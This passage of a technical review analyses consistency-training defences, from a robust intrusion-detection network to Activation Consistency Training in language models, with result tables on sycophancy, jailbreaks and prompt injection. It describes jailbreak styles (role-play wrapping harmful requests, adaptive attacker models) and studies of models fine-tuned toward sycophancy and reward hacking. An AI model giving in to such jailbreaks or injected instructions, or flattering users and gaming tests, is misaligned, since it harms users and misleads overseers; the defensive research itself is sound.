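| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.23% | 12.47% | 8.92% | 15.34% |
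| ADV_NN | 94.88% | 27.00% | 28.70% | 38.29% |
| LARAR | 95.01% | 31.45% | 33.18% | 42.51% |

The transfer attack computes perturbed inputs on a different network. LARAR is about four points better than ADV_NN under each attack, but all these figures are poor for a problem with two classes, where a detector that always gave the more common answer would be right at least half the time. Heydari and Nyarko had reported over 80% for ADV_NN under PGD and FGSM at a budget of 0.15. Their network was less accurate on clean traffic, at 86.04%, and the budget was half as large, so the results don't contradict each other, but they leave open whether LARAR helps at budgets where a detector is still usable.

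The PGD attack was also too short for its budget. It starts each feature at a random point between −0.3 and 0.3 from its clean value and takes ten steps of 0.01, so it can move a feature by at most 0.1 from that starting point. If the gradient's signs stay constant, the average shift in the harmful direction is about 0.09 per feature, compared with 0.3 for FGSM. The small number of steps may explain why PGD did less damage than FGSM to both adversarially trained networks, a pattern that is normally a warning sign of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues attribute the pattern to an iterated attack getting stuck in a local maximum of the loss. Training used the same ten steps, so it seldom included the worst inputs that the budget allowed.

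Nasir and colleagues also propose using the score to detect attacks on a deployed system. The system would flag any input whose score exceeded a threshold based on clean validation data, such as the mean plus 2.5 standard deviations. But the score compares an input with its own clean version, and a deployed detector receives only one of the two. It would need a substitute for the other, such as a copy of the input that it perturbs itself.

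### Why the learned weights became negative

The derivative of LARAR's loss with respect to w_l is 0.3 · R_l. The relative error R_l is never negative, so minimising the loss always pushes the weight down, even below zero. With R_l = 0.1, lowering w_l from 1 to −99 reduces the loss by 3 without any change to the network, and the loss has no lower bound.

The weights ended at −19.286 for the first hidden layer and −19.122 for the second. Because the weights are negative, larger shifts lower the loss. At the end of training, R_1 was 0.1247, so it contributed 0.3 × (−19.286) × 0.1247 ≈ −0.72 to the loss. Doubling R_1 would have lowered that contribution to −1.44.

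The optimiser explains the size of the weights. Adam divides a running average of each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Kingma and Ba (2014) point out in *Adam* that multiplying the gradients by a constant therefore leaves the step unchanged, and that each step is at most about as large as the learning rate. If a gradient always has the same sign and changes slowly, the step is almost exactly equal to the learning rate.

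The following calculation is not in the paper by Nasir and colleagues. They trained on 65,865 records in batches of 64, which makes 1,030 steps per epoch and 20,600 steps in 20 epochs. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that starts at 1 and falls at every step should end near

1 − 20,600 × 0.001 = −19.6

The reported weights are within 0.5 of this, so they mostly reflect the number of training steps. The paper describes a 70–30 split between training and test records, but the numbers it lists make it 80–20. The weights show that 80–20 is correct, because a 70% share would give about 18,000 steps and a weight near −17.0.

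By the same arithmetic, both weights crossed zero after about 1,000 steps, just before the end of the first epoch. LARAR's relative-error term therefore penalized inconsistency for about one epoch and rewarded it for the remaining 19.

Layer 1 had the higher relative error for most of training and ended with the more negative weight, by 0.164. Nasir and colleagues take this as confirmation that training regularised the more vulnerable layer more strongly, but a more negative weight rewards a layer more for shifting. The difference in weights also can't reflect how vulnerable each layer was on average, because Adam cancels the scale of the gradient. If R_1 had been ten times R_2 throughout, both weights would have fallen at the same rate.

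A small lag in Adam can explain the 0.164. Adam's running average of squared gradients reaches back about 1,000 steps, so while a score is falling, the average is slightly too high and the steps are slightly too short. During training, R_1 fell from 0.1562 to 0.1247 and R_2 from 0.1715 to 0.1140. If both declined steadily, the lag would give final weights of about −19.4 and −19.2. Layer 2's weight probably lagged because its score fell more.

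### What could explain LARAR's gain

The relative errors fell even though raising them would have lowered the loss for most of training, so other terms must have pushed them down. The most direct candidate is the smoothing term F, a squared-distance penalty on the last hidden layer with a fixed positive weight. For a shift of length s, F adds 0.5 · s² to the loss, while the R_2 term, at its final weight, subtracts 5.7 · s/‖h‖. If the layer's 64 units have a typical size of 1, then ‖h‖ = 8 and the slopes of the two terms cancel at s ≈ 0.7, a relative error of about 0.09. Above that, the squared term has the steeper slope, so the net effect is to shrink the shift. The first hidden layer has no smoothing term, and its relative error fell less.

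ADV_NN has the same smoothing term, so F can't explain why LARAR did better. The auxiliary classifiers could explain part of the improvement. In the paper's ablation, adding them alone raised accuracy from 28.70% to 29.98%, and adding the learned weights alone raised it to 30.87%. Nasir and colleagues conclude that the learned weights are the most effective component. The paper reports no spread between runs for these figures, so a difference of two points could be partly chance. Rewarding hidden shifts might also help indirectly, for instance by making the later layer train on more disturbed activations.

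The ablation doesn't include a version with both weights fixed at 1, which would keep the relative-error term a penalty throughout. Without that version, the results don't show whether penalising relative error helps this detector, let alone whether adapting the weights helps.

### Learning weights without a runaway

Restricting the weights to positive values would not be enough to repair LARAR, because minimisation would then drive them to zero. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, warned that weights learned directly in a linear sum quickly converge to zero. Their remedy is the uncertainty weighting described earlier. For layer penalties, its loss is

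Σ_l [ R_l / (2σ_l²) + ln σ_l ]

Lowering the layer weight, 1/(2σ_l²), requires raising σ_l, which the logarithmic term penalises. The best weight is 1/(2R_l). In practice, Kendall and colleagues train s_l = ln σ_l², which keeps the weight positive and avoids dividing by zero.

For LARAR's final scores, this formula gives weights of 4.0 for layer 1 and 4.4 for layer 2. It prevents the runaway but gives more weight to layer 2, the less disturbed layer, which is the opposite of what LARAR is meant to do.

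Uncertainty weighting can also reward a network for making a layer's output nearly the same for every input, which drives the consistency penalty R_l toward zero. With the best weight, the layer contributes ½ + ½ ln R_l to the loss, and this term falls without limit as R_l approaches zero. Kendall and colleagues designed the method for tasks such as estimating depth from a photograph, where real errors keep the loss above zero. Cutting R_l from 0.1 to 0.0001 would lower the total loss by 3.45, more than the cross-entropy of 2.30 for a ten-class network that assigns every class equal probability. A minimum value for σ_l limits this reward.

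GradNorm avoids both problems by setting weights from gradient lengths and training progress. Let G_l be the length of the gradient of w_l R_l at some shared weights, and let Ḡ be the average of G_l over the layers. Let r_l be the ratio of R_l to its initial value, divided by the average of that ratio over the layers. GradNorm adjusts the layer weights to minimise

Σ_l | G_l − Ḡ · r_l^α |

It holds the target Ḡ · r_l^α constant during this step, which stops the weights from all drifting to zero. It then rescales the weights to sum to the number of losses. With α = 0, all gradients should have equal length. A larger α gives longer gradients to the penalties that have improved least.

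In LARAR, layer 1 ended at 80% of its initial relative error and layer 2 at 66%, so r_1 is 1.09 and r_2 is 0.91. With α = 1.5, layer 1's target gradient would be about 32% longer than layer 2's. This resembles the allocation Nasir and colleagues wanted, although the difference comes from layer 1's slower progress rather than its vulnerability itself.

*GradNorm* tested the method on a network that performs three tasks on photographs of rooms. Compared with equal weights, the method reduced the depth error from 0.944 to 0.925 metres and the object-labelling error from 70.1% to 67.8%. In the paper's toy problems, it was more stable than uncertainty weighting, whose weights grew too large as the losses fell because nothing fixed their sum. None of these experiments used consistency penalties.

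The closest match to LARAR's aim is to choose the weights that make the penalty as large as possible while the network tries to make it small:

min over θ of max over w of Σ_l w_l R_l, with every w_l ≥ 0 and Σ_l w_l = 1

The permitted weights form a simplex, the set of all ways to divide a total of 1 among the layers. Since the sum is linear in w, its maximum puts all the weight on the layer with the largest R_l, so the network minimises its worst layer's relative error. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a stable way to train such an objective, with groups of training examples in place of layers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the update in full. For layers, it becomes

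w_l ← w_l · exp(η R_l), then divide all the weights by their sum

Here η is the step size for the weights. If R_1 and R_2 stayed at LARAR's final values, weights that started equal would reach about 0.74 and 0.26 after 1,000 steps with η = 0.1. If training then reduced R_1 below R_2, weight would shift back to layer 2. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) still alternates ascent on the weights with descent on the model in this way. Khalooei and colleagues suggested distributionally robust optimisation, the family this method belongs to, as future work for AT-LR.

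Results from Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the weights would matter when some training losses remain large. When networks were trained to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, the method reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group with standard regularisation, no better than ordinary training. Both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, which left no large losses to reweight. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters, the method reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Layer weights could fail in the same way if a network becomes consistent on its training images but not on new ones.

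A worst-layer objective also needs scores that are comparable across layers. Otherwise, a layer whose relative error is highest for harmless reasons could receive nearly all the weight. Dividing each R_l by a reference value for that layer, such as its average in an adversarially trained network without the penalty, would reduce this problem.

### Attacks through intermediate features

Measuring vulnerability under the training attack can miss weaknesses inside the network that another attack would expose. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that adversarially trained networks that were robust to input attacks were still highly vulnerable to attacks applied directly to their hidden layers.

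In *LAFEAT* (2021), Yu, Gao and Xu used such weaknesses to attack the input. They trained a small classifier on the output of an intermediate layer and ran PGD on that classifier's loss instead of the network's own. The resulting images often fooled the whole network and sharply reduced the accuracy of several published defences.

Two of the defended models they examined came from papers that had checked for gradient masking. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) both report that iterated attacks are more effective than one-step attacks, and that attacks with full access to the network are more effective than those without it. Passing these checks therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack through the hidden layers.

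There are no published results for AT-LR or LARAR against an attack of this kind. LARAR would be easy to test because its auxiliary classifiers already predict the label from each hidden layer, so an attacker with full access could use them without training new ones.

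## Activation Consistency Training in language models

An attacker changes a language model's input by adding words rather than shifting pixel values. A user might write "I think the answer is B" above a multiple-choice question, which often makes a model agree with a wrong answer, a failure known as sycophancy. A user might also wrap a request for bomb-making instructions in a story about a chemist. This is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) introduced Activation Consistency Training (ACT), which trains a model so that its hidden activations on a prompt wrapped in such text match those on the clean prompt.

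Unlike adversarial training, ACT doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. The added text can be longer than the original prompt, as long as a person judges that it doesn't change the right response. The wrapped prompts are prepared in advance, so no attack runs during training. Stability training also ran no attack during training. It used random noise instead, and the resulting models had almost no robustness to PGD, so testing ACT against attackers who adapt to it is important.

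### Patching activations by hand

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. Attention lets each position use information from earlier ones, so an opinion at the start of a prompt can influence every later position.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether matching activations would help. They recorded the model's residual stream on a clean question, then ran the model on the wrapped version and overwrote its activations with the recorded values. They padded the start of the prompts to line up the positions, and stopped patching when the model began its response.

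The patching experiment used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and questions from MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. In each wrapped prompt, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model avoided that answer 49% of the time without patching, 65% with patching at layer 20 alone, and 86% with patching at every layer.

Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model reading the suggestion after the patching had stopped. Factual errors could explain almost all of it. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick any particular one 13% of the time even without a suggestion. So 86% is probably close to the most that consistency can achieve with this model.

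### The loss

ACT trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself, without patching:

ACT loss = average over l and t of ‖ h_{l,t}(wrapped) − sg( h⁰_{l,t}(clean) ) ‖²

Here l runs over the layers and t over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. h is the residual stream of the model in training, h⁰ is that of the initial model, and sg is a stop-gradient. (*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares this target with attention patterns and the outputs of MLP blocks.)

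ACT's targets, unlike AR-AT's, stay fixed during training, which removes two of the shortcuts described earlier. Producing the same activations for every prompt would give a high loss because the targets differ between prompts, and shrinking all the activations would also raise the loss. ACT can therefore train without a separate task loss, since the initial model's activations already reflect what it has learned.

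The residual stream has the same width in every layer, so the plain average over layers needs no correction for width. Added text changes the number of token positions, however, so the method must specify which positions to compare. Irpan and colleagues first trained consistency at all positions, which led to divergent behaviour. They then restricted the loss to the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. This run includes the whole question and its options if the user's opinion comes before them, but only the closing tokens of the chat format if the opinion comes last. The restriction weakened ACT against jailbreaks that add text at the end, although it still had some effect.

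Matching only the final tokens guarantees less than full patching does. The model computes the first token of its response from the top-layer activation at the last prompt position, so a perfect match there gives the same probabilities for that token. When it computes later tokens, the model can also attend to the positions that hold the added text, which the loss doesn't cover. A response could therefore start the same way and still drift towards the user's opinion.

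Irpan and colleagues multiplied the ACT loss by 0.0001 because they found that even small gradients from it can change the model's behaviour a lot. They trained with AdamW, which largely cancels the scale of a loss used alone, so the weight should matter most when ACT is combined with another loss. To save memory, they updated only the parameters in the attention blocks. Added text can affect later positions only through those blocks.

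### Training on outputs instead

The comparison method is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues developed earlier to reduce biased reasoning. The initial model first answers the clean prompt. It is then fine-tuned to give exactly that answer to the wrapped prompt, with the usual cross-entropy loss on each token.

BCT is closely related to the KL penalties on classifier outputs. If the answers are random samples from the initial model, BCT's average gradient equals that of KL(clean‖wrapped) with a stop-gradient on the clean side. ACT needs only the prompts, whereas BCT also needs a generated answer for each prompt.

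Both methods use the model's current behaviour as the target. This avoids training a new model on answers from an older, weaker one, which can make the new model less capable. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's leading models in 2025, on sycophancy data with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

### Sycophancy results

For training, Irpan and colleagues used questions from three other collections and added a user's preference for a wrong answer. They then tested on MMLU, with a wrong suggestion to measure sycophancy and without one to measure accuracy:

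| Model | Avoids suggested answer: initial | ACT | BCT | MMLU accuracy: initial | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

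On the four Gemma models, ACT gained 11 to 15 points and BCT 10 to 13. For Gemma 2 2B, ACT achieved about 40% of the improvement from full patching, roughly as much as patching one layer.

Irpan and colleagues' conclusion that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy equally well holds for the Gemma models but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On that model, ACT reduced sycophancy by 0.7 points, which is within sampling error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. BCT reduced sycophancy by 3.2 points, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The initial model already avoided most wrong suggestions, but its high accuracy suggests that it could still have improved.

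A further test on Gemma 2 2B updated only the second half of the layers. This lowered the rate at which the model avoided the suggested answer from 64.0% to 60.0%, but raised its MMLU accuracy from 58.6% to 60.0%. The test restricted which weights could change, not which layers the penalty compared, so its apparent conflict with the preference for late layers in image classifiers may not be real.

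### Jailbreaks and refused requests

For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a harmful request, and the wrapped prompt adds role-play, prefixes, suffixes or a long list of harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, and the share of harmless, jailbreak-style requests from WildJailbreak that the models answered.

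| Model | Successful attacks: initial | ACT | BCT | Harmless requests answered: initial | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

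BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT on every model, but it also made every model refuse more harmless requests. The increase was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which initially refused 6% of harmless requests, then 12% after ACT and 24% after BCT, averaged over WildJailbreak and a second benign test, XSTest. These two tests contain only 191 prompts, all chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so refusals in ordinary use would be much rarer. Some of BCT's other training settings gave weaker protection but caused fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues also left out the training examples that developers normally add to teach a model to answer such requests.

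Training Gemini 2.5 Flash with the ACT and BCT losses together gave almost the same result as BCT alone. The average attack success rate was 6.6% with both and 5.7% with BCT, and the refusal rate was 24% either way. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradient dominated because ACT's loss weight was so small. Measuring the lengths of the two gradients, as in the procedure for setting layer weights, would test this directly.

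### Do the two methods learn different solutions?

Consistent outputs don't require consistent activations, because two activations can differ mainly in directions that later layers don't use. Training with one loss therefore may not lower the other. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, BCT increased the distance between clean and wrapped activations, and ACT barely reduced BCT's cross-entropy.

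In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that the solutions have more in common than these curves suggest, in that none of the methods removed the route by which hints reach the answer. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with ACT, BCT and two other consistency methods on the same questions. They then examined a few attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, that were already known to carry a user's hint to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining hint-induced errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

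ACT worked mainly in the layers before those heads on both models, as did BCT on Gemma. On Llama, about a quarter of BCT's effect came from the layers after them. ACT and BCT therefore change activations differently, but both mostly weaken a mechanism without removing it.

In the same experiments, training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones, a problem that tests with only wrong hints can't detect. This follows from the losses, both of which are lowest when the model ignores the hint completely. Gupta and colleagues tried using correct labels to choose BCT's training answers, but this mostly weakened its effect on both kinds of hint instead of limiting it to wrong ones.

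ACT's effect also depended on the hint's position. All the training hints came before the question. For hints that had been about equally persuasive to the original Llama model, ACT removed 82% of their harmful influence when they came before the answer options and 17% when they came after. BCT's effect also faded for later hints, even though BCT is not restricted to shared final tokens as ACT is. Training BCT with hints in several positions made it work at the end of the prompt too, so the narrow training data must be a large part of the cause.

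### Five reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their response. BCT has to train on all of it, while ACT still trains only on the prompt. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares the two methods on five such models. The jailbreaks in the study reword the whole request, so the clean and wrapped prompts share only about six tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. ACT compares activations only at those tokens.

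They trained on about 100 jailbreak pairs per model. To limit side effects, they added the same loss on ordinary harmless prompts, using the initial model's behaviour on the identical prompt as the target. They then tested with fixed jailbreaks and with an adaptive attacker, a second language model trained by reinforcement learning to break each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts per request, and a single success counted as a break.

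| Model | Fixed attacks: initial | ACT | BCT | Adaptive attacks: initial | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

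Under adaptive attack, ACT outperformed BCT on four models and matched it on the fifth. This reverses the ranking that Irpan and colleagues found for jailbreaks. Chains of thought may explain the reversal, but the two methods were also trained differently. Shah and colleagues tuned ACT's settings for each model and ran it for up to 70 epochs, but mostly used a single recipe for BCT, so the comparison may favour ACT.

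ACT also reduced MMLU accuracy more than BCT did, by 2.7 to 7.9 points compared with 0.4 to 2.4. MMLU contains no harmless requests that look harmful, so it doesn't measure whether ACT's stronger defence came with more needless refusals.

BCT's weakness may come from its fixed training answers rather than from training on outputs. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had the model respond to the wrapped prompt at each training step. A frozen copy that saw the clean prompt then scored every token of the response. Across three models, this method stopped nearly 99% of adaptive jailbreaks, compared with 87% for BCT. It also reduced sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT reduced them to 11.2%.

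Shah and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the model is supposed to process, such as a document. Neither method was good enough against an adaptive attacker with eight attempts. On Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded in 59% of cases after ACT and 94% after BCT. On GPT-OSS-20B the figures were 37% and 57%, and on Gemma-4-E4B the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time after either method. BCT was slightly better on Phi-4-reasoning, but that model's accuracy on the clean tasks had fallen from 69.6% to 6.7%.

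One experiment suggests why ACT held up better against jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's chain of thought with one in which the undefended model had decided to comply. After ACT, all five models still refused at least 98% of the requests, while most of the BCT models followed the inserted reasoning. ACT changes the activations before the reasoning starts, so the model's refusals depend less on the reasoning's content.

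On Qwen3-8B, much of that change was a shift in a single direction. Shah and colleagues found this direction by averaging the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original's at the shared tokens, then scaled it to length 1 in each layer. Adding ten times this direction made the original model refuse every jailbreak, but also 21% of harmless prompts. Subtracting the same amount cut the ACT model's refusals to 1%. Both interventions also worked on Qwen3-1.7B, though with more false refusals, and worked only partially on the other three models.

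Moving all prompts towards refusal would be an easy way to lower the loss on every jailbreak pair, because the clean prompt in each pair is a request the model refuses. Only the loss on the harmless prompts in the added term counteracts this shift.

### Entrenching bad behaviour

Consistency training makes the model's behaviour on clean prompts the target, whether that behaviour is good or bad. Suppose a model helps with 80% of harmful requests when users ask directly and 50% when they wrap the request in a story. Training it to respond to the wrapped version as it does to the clean one would make it help with 80% of both. To avoid making a model consistently unsafe, Irpan and colleagues kept only the requests that the model refused when asked directly.

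Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency methods to models that already misbehaved. They made 108 such models by fine-tuning open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways. To induce sycophancy, they used about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. The other three behaviours were reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task), emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after training on risky financial advice) and reliance on a spurious cue in restaurant reviews.

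They ran ACT and BCT 20 times on each problem, using models of up to 20 billion parameters. The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour and the share of runs in which it fell:

| Problem | Change after ACT | Runs improved | Change after BCT | Runs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 points | 100% | −48.5 points | 95% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 points | 95% | −17.5 points | 95% |
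| Spurious cue | +9.5 points | 30% | −13.2 points | 70% |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points | 10% | +10.0 points | 35% |

ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs. BCT made it worse in 13, which could be due to chance. Africa and Mani explain the contrast with Irpan and colleagues' results by noting that their own models were already sycophantic before training, often even on the clean prompts. They suggest that reward hacking fell because it varies from prompt to prompt, whereas agreeing with the user is a stable habit that consistency training reinforces.

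The general principle is sound, but it may not fully explain these numbers. In the paper's example of a sycophancy pair, the clean prompt simply asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It contains no opinion to agree with, so the clean response could be wrong but not sycophantic. Lost ability is another possible cause. After ACT and BCT, the models averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. A model that can no longer calculate will struggle to correct a user's arithmetic, and it will also be worse at gaming tests. (The averages for individual models in the paper are hard to reconcile with these figures, so the size of the loss is uncertain.)

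The other five methods, which fine-tune a model on answers it generates or selects itself, give evidence of entrenchment without such a collapse in ability. They raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but changed it by only −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

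## Comparing distances and layer weights inside a transformer

ACT penalizes squared distance in the residual stream and weights every layer equally. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) tests penalties on two other parts of the transformer and compares several distances and layer weightings.

### Penalties on MLP states and attention patterns

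Each transformer layer has an attention block, which copies information between token positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. The MLP first computes a wide vector of hidden units,

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

where x is the block's input, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Another matrix then shrinks h back to the width of the residual stream. In Gemma-3-4B, x has 2,560 entries and h has 10,240.

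MLP Consistency Training (MLPCT) penalises the cosine distance between these hidden vectors:

MLPCT loss = average over l and t of [ 1 − cos( h_{l,t}(wrapped), h_{l,t}(clean) ) ]

Here l runs over the layers and t over the tokens that the two prompts share. Attention Consistency Training (AttCT) compares attention weights instead. For each token, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones, so its weights A already form a probability distribution:

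AttCT loss = average over l, heads and t of JSD( A_{l,t}(clean) ‖ A_{l,t}(wrapped) )

JSD is Jensen-Shannon divergence. As in ACT, the clean targets come from the original model and stay fixed.

Both methods train only the attention projections, the matrices that each attention block applies to its inputs and outputs. They use LoRA, which adds a small trainable matrix to each chosen projection, and leave the MLP weights unchanged. Since the MLP computes the same function on both prompts, its hidden units can match only if attention produces matching inputs.

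Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the question and 20% to the user's remark "I think the answer is B". Its output is 0.8 times the question's vector plus 0.2 times the remark's. Training can lower the 20% by changing the query and key projections (W_Q and W_K), which determine the attention weights. It can also change the value and output projections (W_V and W_O), which determine what the head copies, so that the remark contributes nothing harmful. Gautam and colleagues describe both kinds of change as rerouting information, although only the first changes where the model attends.

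Because h has four times as many entries as x, two different inputs will almost never produce the same hidden vector. A perfect match in MLPCT therefore requires nearly the same input to the MLP, so MLPCT's goal is close to ACT's. AttCT is looser in one respect, since a head can attend to the same positions and still copy different content from them. But if no head at a shared position attended to the added text in any layer, that text could not influence the shared positions.

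### The MLPCT ablation

The ablation measures bias as the difference between two rates:

bias = P(model picks the suggested answer, with the suggestion) − P(model picks it, without the suggestion)

If a model picks a particular wrong answer 60% of the time when the user suggests it and 8% of the time otherwise, its bias is 0.52. Subtracting the 8% removes errors the model would have made anyway.

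Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B for one epoch on 4,000 sycophancy prompts and tested it on MMLU questions. Its bias before training was 0.532. The default version uses cosine distance on all layers with equal weights and trains W_Q and W_V. Every other row changes one setting:

| Setting | Bias after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.070 | 87% |
| Distance: smooth L1 | 0.094 | 82% |
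| Distance: squared error | 0.164 | 69% |
| Distance: normalised squared error | 0.358 | 33% |
| Layers: last half | 0.092 | 83% |
| Layers: last quarter | 0.108 | 80% |
| Layer weights: "exponential decay" | 0.072 | 86% |
| Layer weights: "linear decay" | 0.074 | 86% |
| Trained projections: W_Q, W_K and W_V | 0.060 | 89% |
| Trained projections: all four | 0.036 | 93% |
| Activations normalised first | 0.064 | 88% |

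Every bias figure is a multiple of 0.002, which suggests the test had 500 questions. If so, cosine leads smooth L1 by a net 12 answers and squared error by a net 47. The layer weightings differ by one or two answers.

Sukratii, in *MLP-CT Sycophancy Checkpoints*, reports a bias of 0.070 for Gemma-3-4B after training all four projections with normalisation. The bias is 0.036 in the ablation that trains all four projections without normalisation, and 0.039 for MLPCT on this model in the paper's main results. This spread gives a sense of the noise, and it is about as large as the gap between penalising all layers and penalising only the last quarter. The large losses from squared error and its normalised version are harder to attribute to chance.

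Smooth L1 is quadratic for small differences and linear for larger ones, so it limits the influence of any single unit. Its ranking between cosine and squared error would make sense if a few large activations dominate the squared error. However, the four distances differ greatly in scale, and the ablation used one learning rate for all of them, so a differently scaled squared error might have done better.

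### Why normalised squared error did badly

Gautam and colleagues suggest that normalising the activations before squaring removes informative differences in size between active and inactive MLP units. This explanation doesn't fit the most natural kind of normalisation, which scales each token's vector to length 1. That divides every unit by the same number, so a unit that was 50 times as active as another still is. Only the vector's overall length is lost. Cosine distance also ignores that length, yet it gave the best result.

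In fact, the two losses would be proportional. By the unit-vector identity given earlier, the squared distance between unit vectors is twice their cosine distance. Averaging over the d units of the layer gives

normalised squared error = (2/d) · (1 − cos φ)

With d = 10,240, this is 1/5,120 of the cosine loss, so a cosine distance of 0.1 becomes a loss of about 0.00002. The gradients point in the same direction but are 5,120 times smaller.

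Adam-type optimisers cancel most changes in gradient scale, but they add a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the number they divide by. If a parameter's gradient under the cosine loss is steadily 10⁻⁵, the step is almost full size. If that gradient is 5,120 times smaller, about 2 × 10⁻⁹, the step falls to about a sixth of full size. The model would then learn the same thing more slowly, and after one epoch the distance would appear to have failed.

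The formulas suggest this cause but don't establish it. The settings that Sukratii published with the trained models include a normalisation switch but don't define the operation. If it scales a whole layer or batch together, the losses are no longer proportional. Scaling each vector separately can't change the cosine, and normalising before taking the cosine moved the bias by only three answers in 500, which fits per-vector scaling. A direct test would be to multiply the normalised loss by 5,120 and train again. If the switch scales each vector separately, the result should match the cosine row.

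ACT is also sensitive to scale, so a published loss weight is of little use without the formula it multiplies. In *ACT Sycophancy Checkpoints*, Sukratii sums the squared differences over the width of the residual stream and multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁴ for Llama 3.1 8B. The multiplier for the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models is 5 × 10⁻⁵, to keep Gemma's residual stream from growing too large. Africa and Mani also use 10⁻⁴, but with a mean squared error, to prevent overflow from activations that can exceed 300. If they average over a stream 4,096 units wide, their penalty is 4,096 times weaker than the sum with the same multiplier.

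### Layer selection and layer weights

The formulas printed for the two "decay" schedules actually increase with depth. With L layers numbered from 0, they are

linear: w_l = (l + 1) / L

exponential: w_l = 2^(l/L) − 1

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the linear weight rises from 0.03 in the first layer to 1 in the last, and the exponential weight rises from 0 to 0.96. Both schedules put about three quarters of the total weight on the last half of the network. The ablation tested only schedules that favour late layers, unless the code numbers its layers starting from the last one.

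Equal weighting did no worse than either schedule, possibly because a penalty on a late layer also trains the attention projections in all the layers before it. That would also explain how a penalty on only the last quarter of the layers could remove 80% of the bias.

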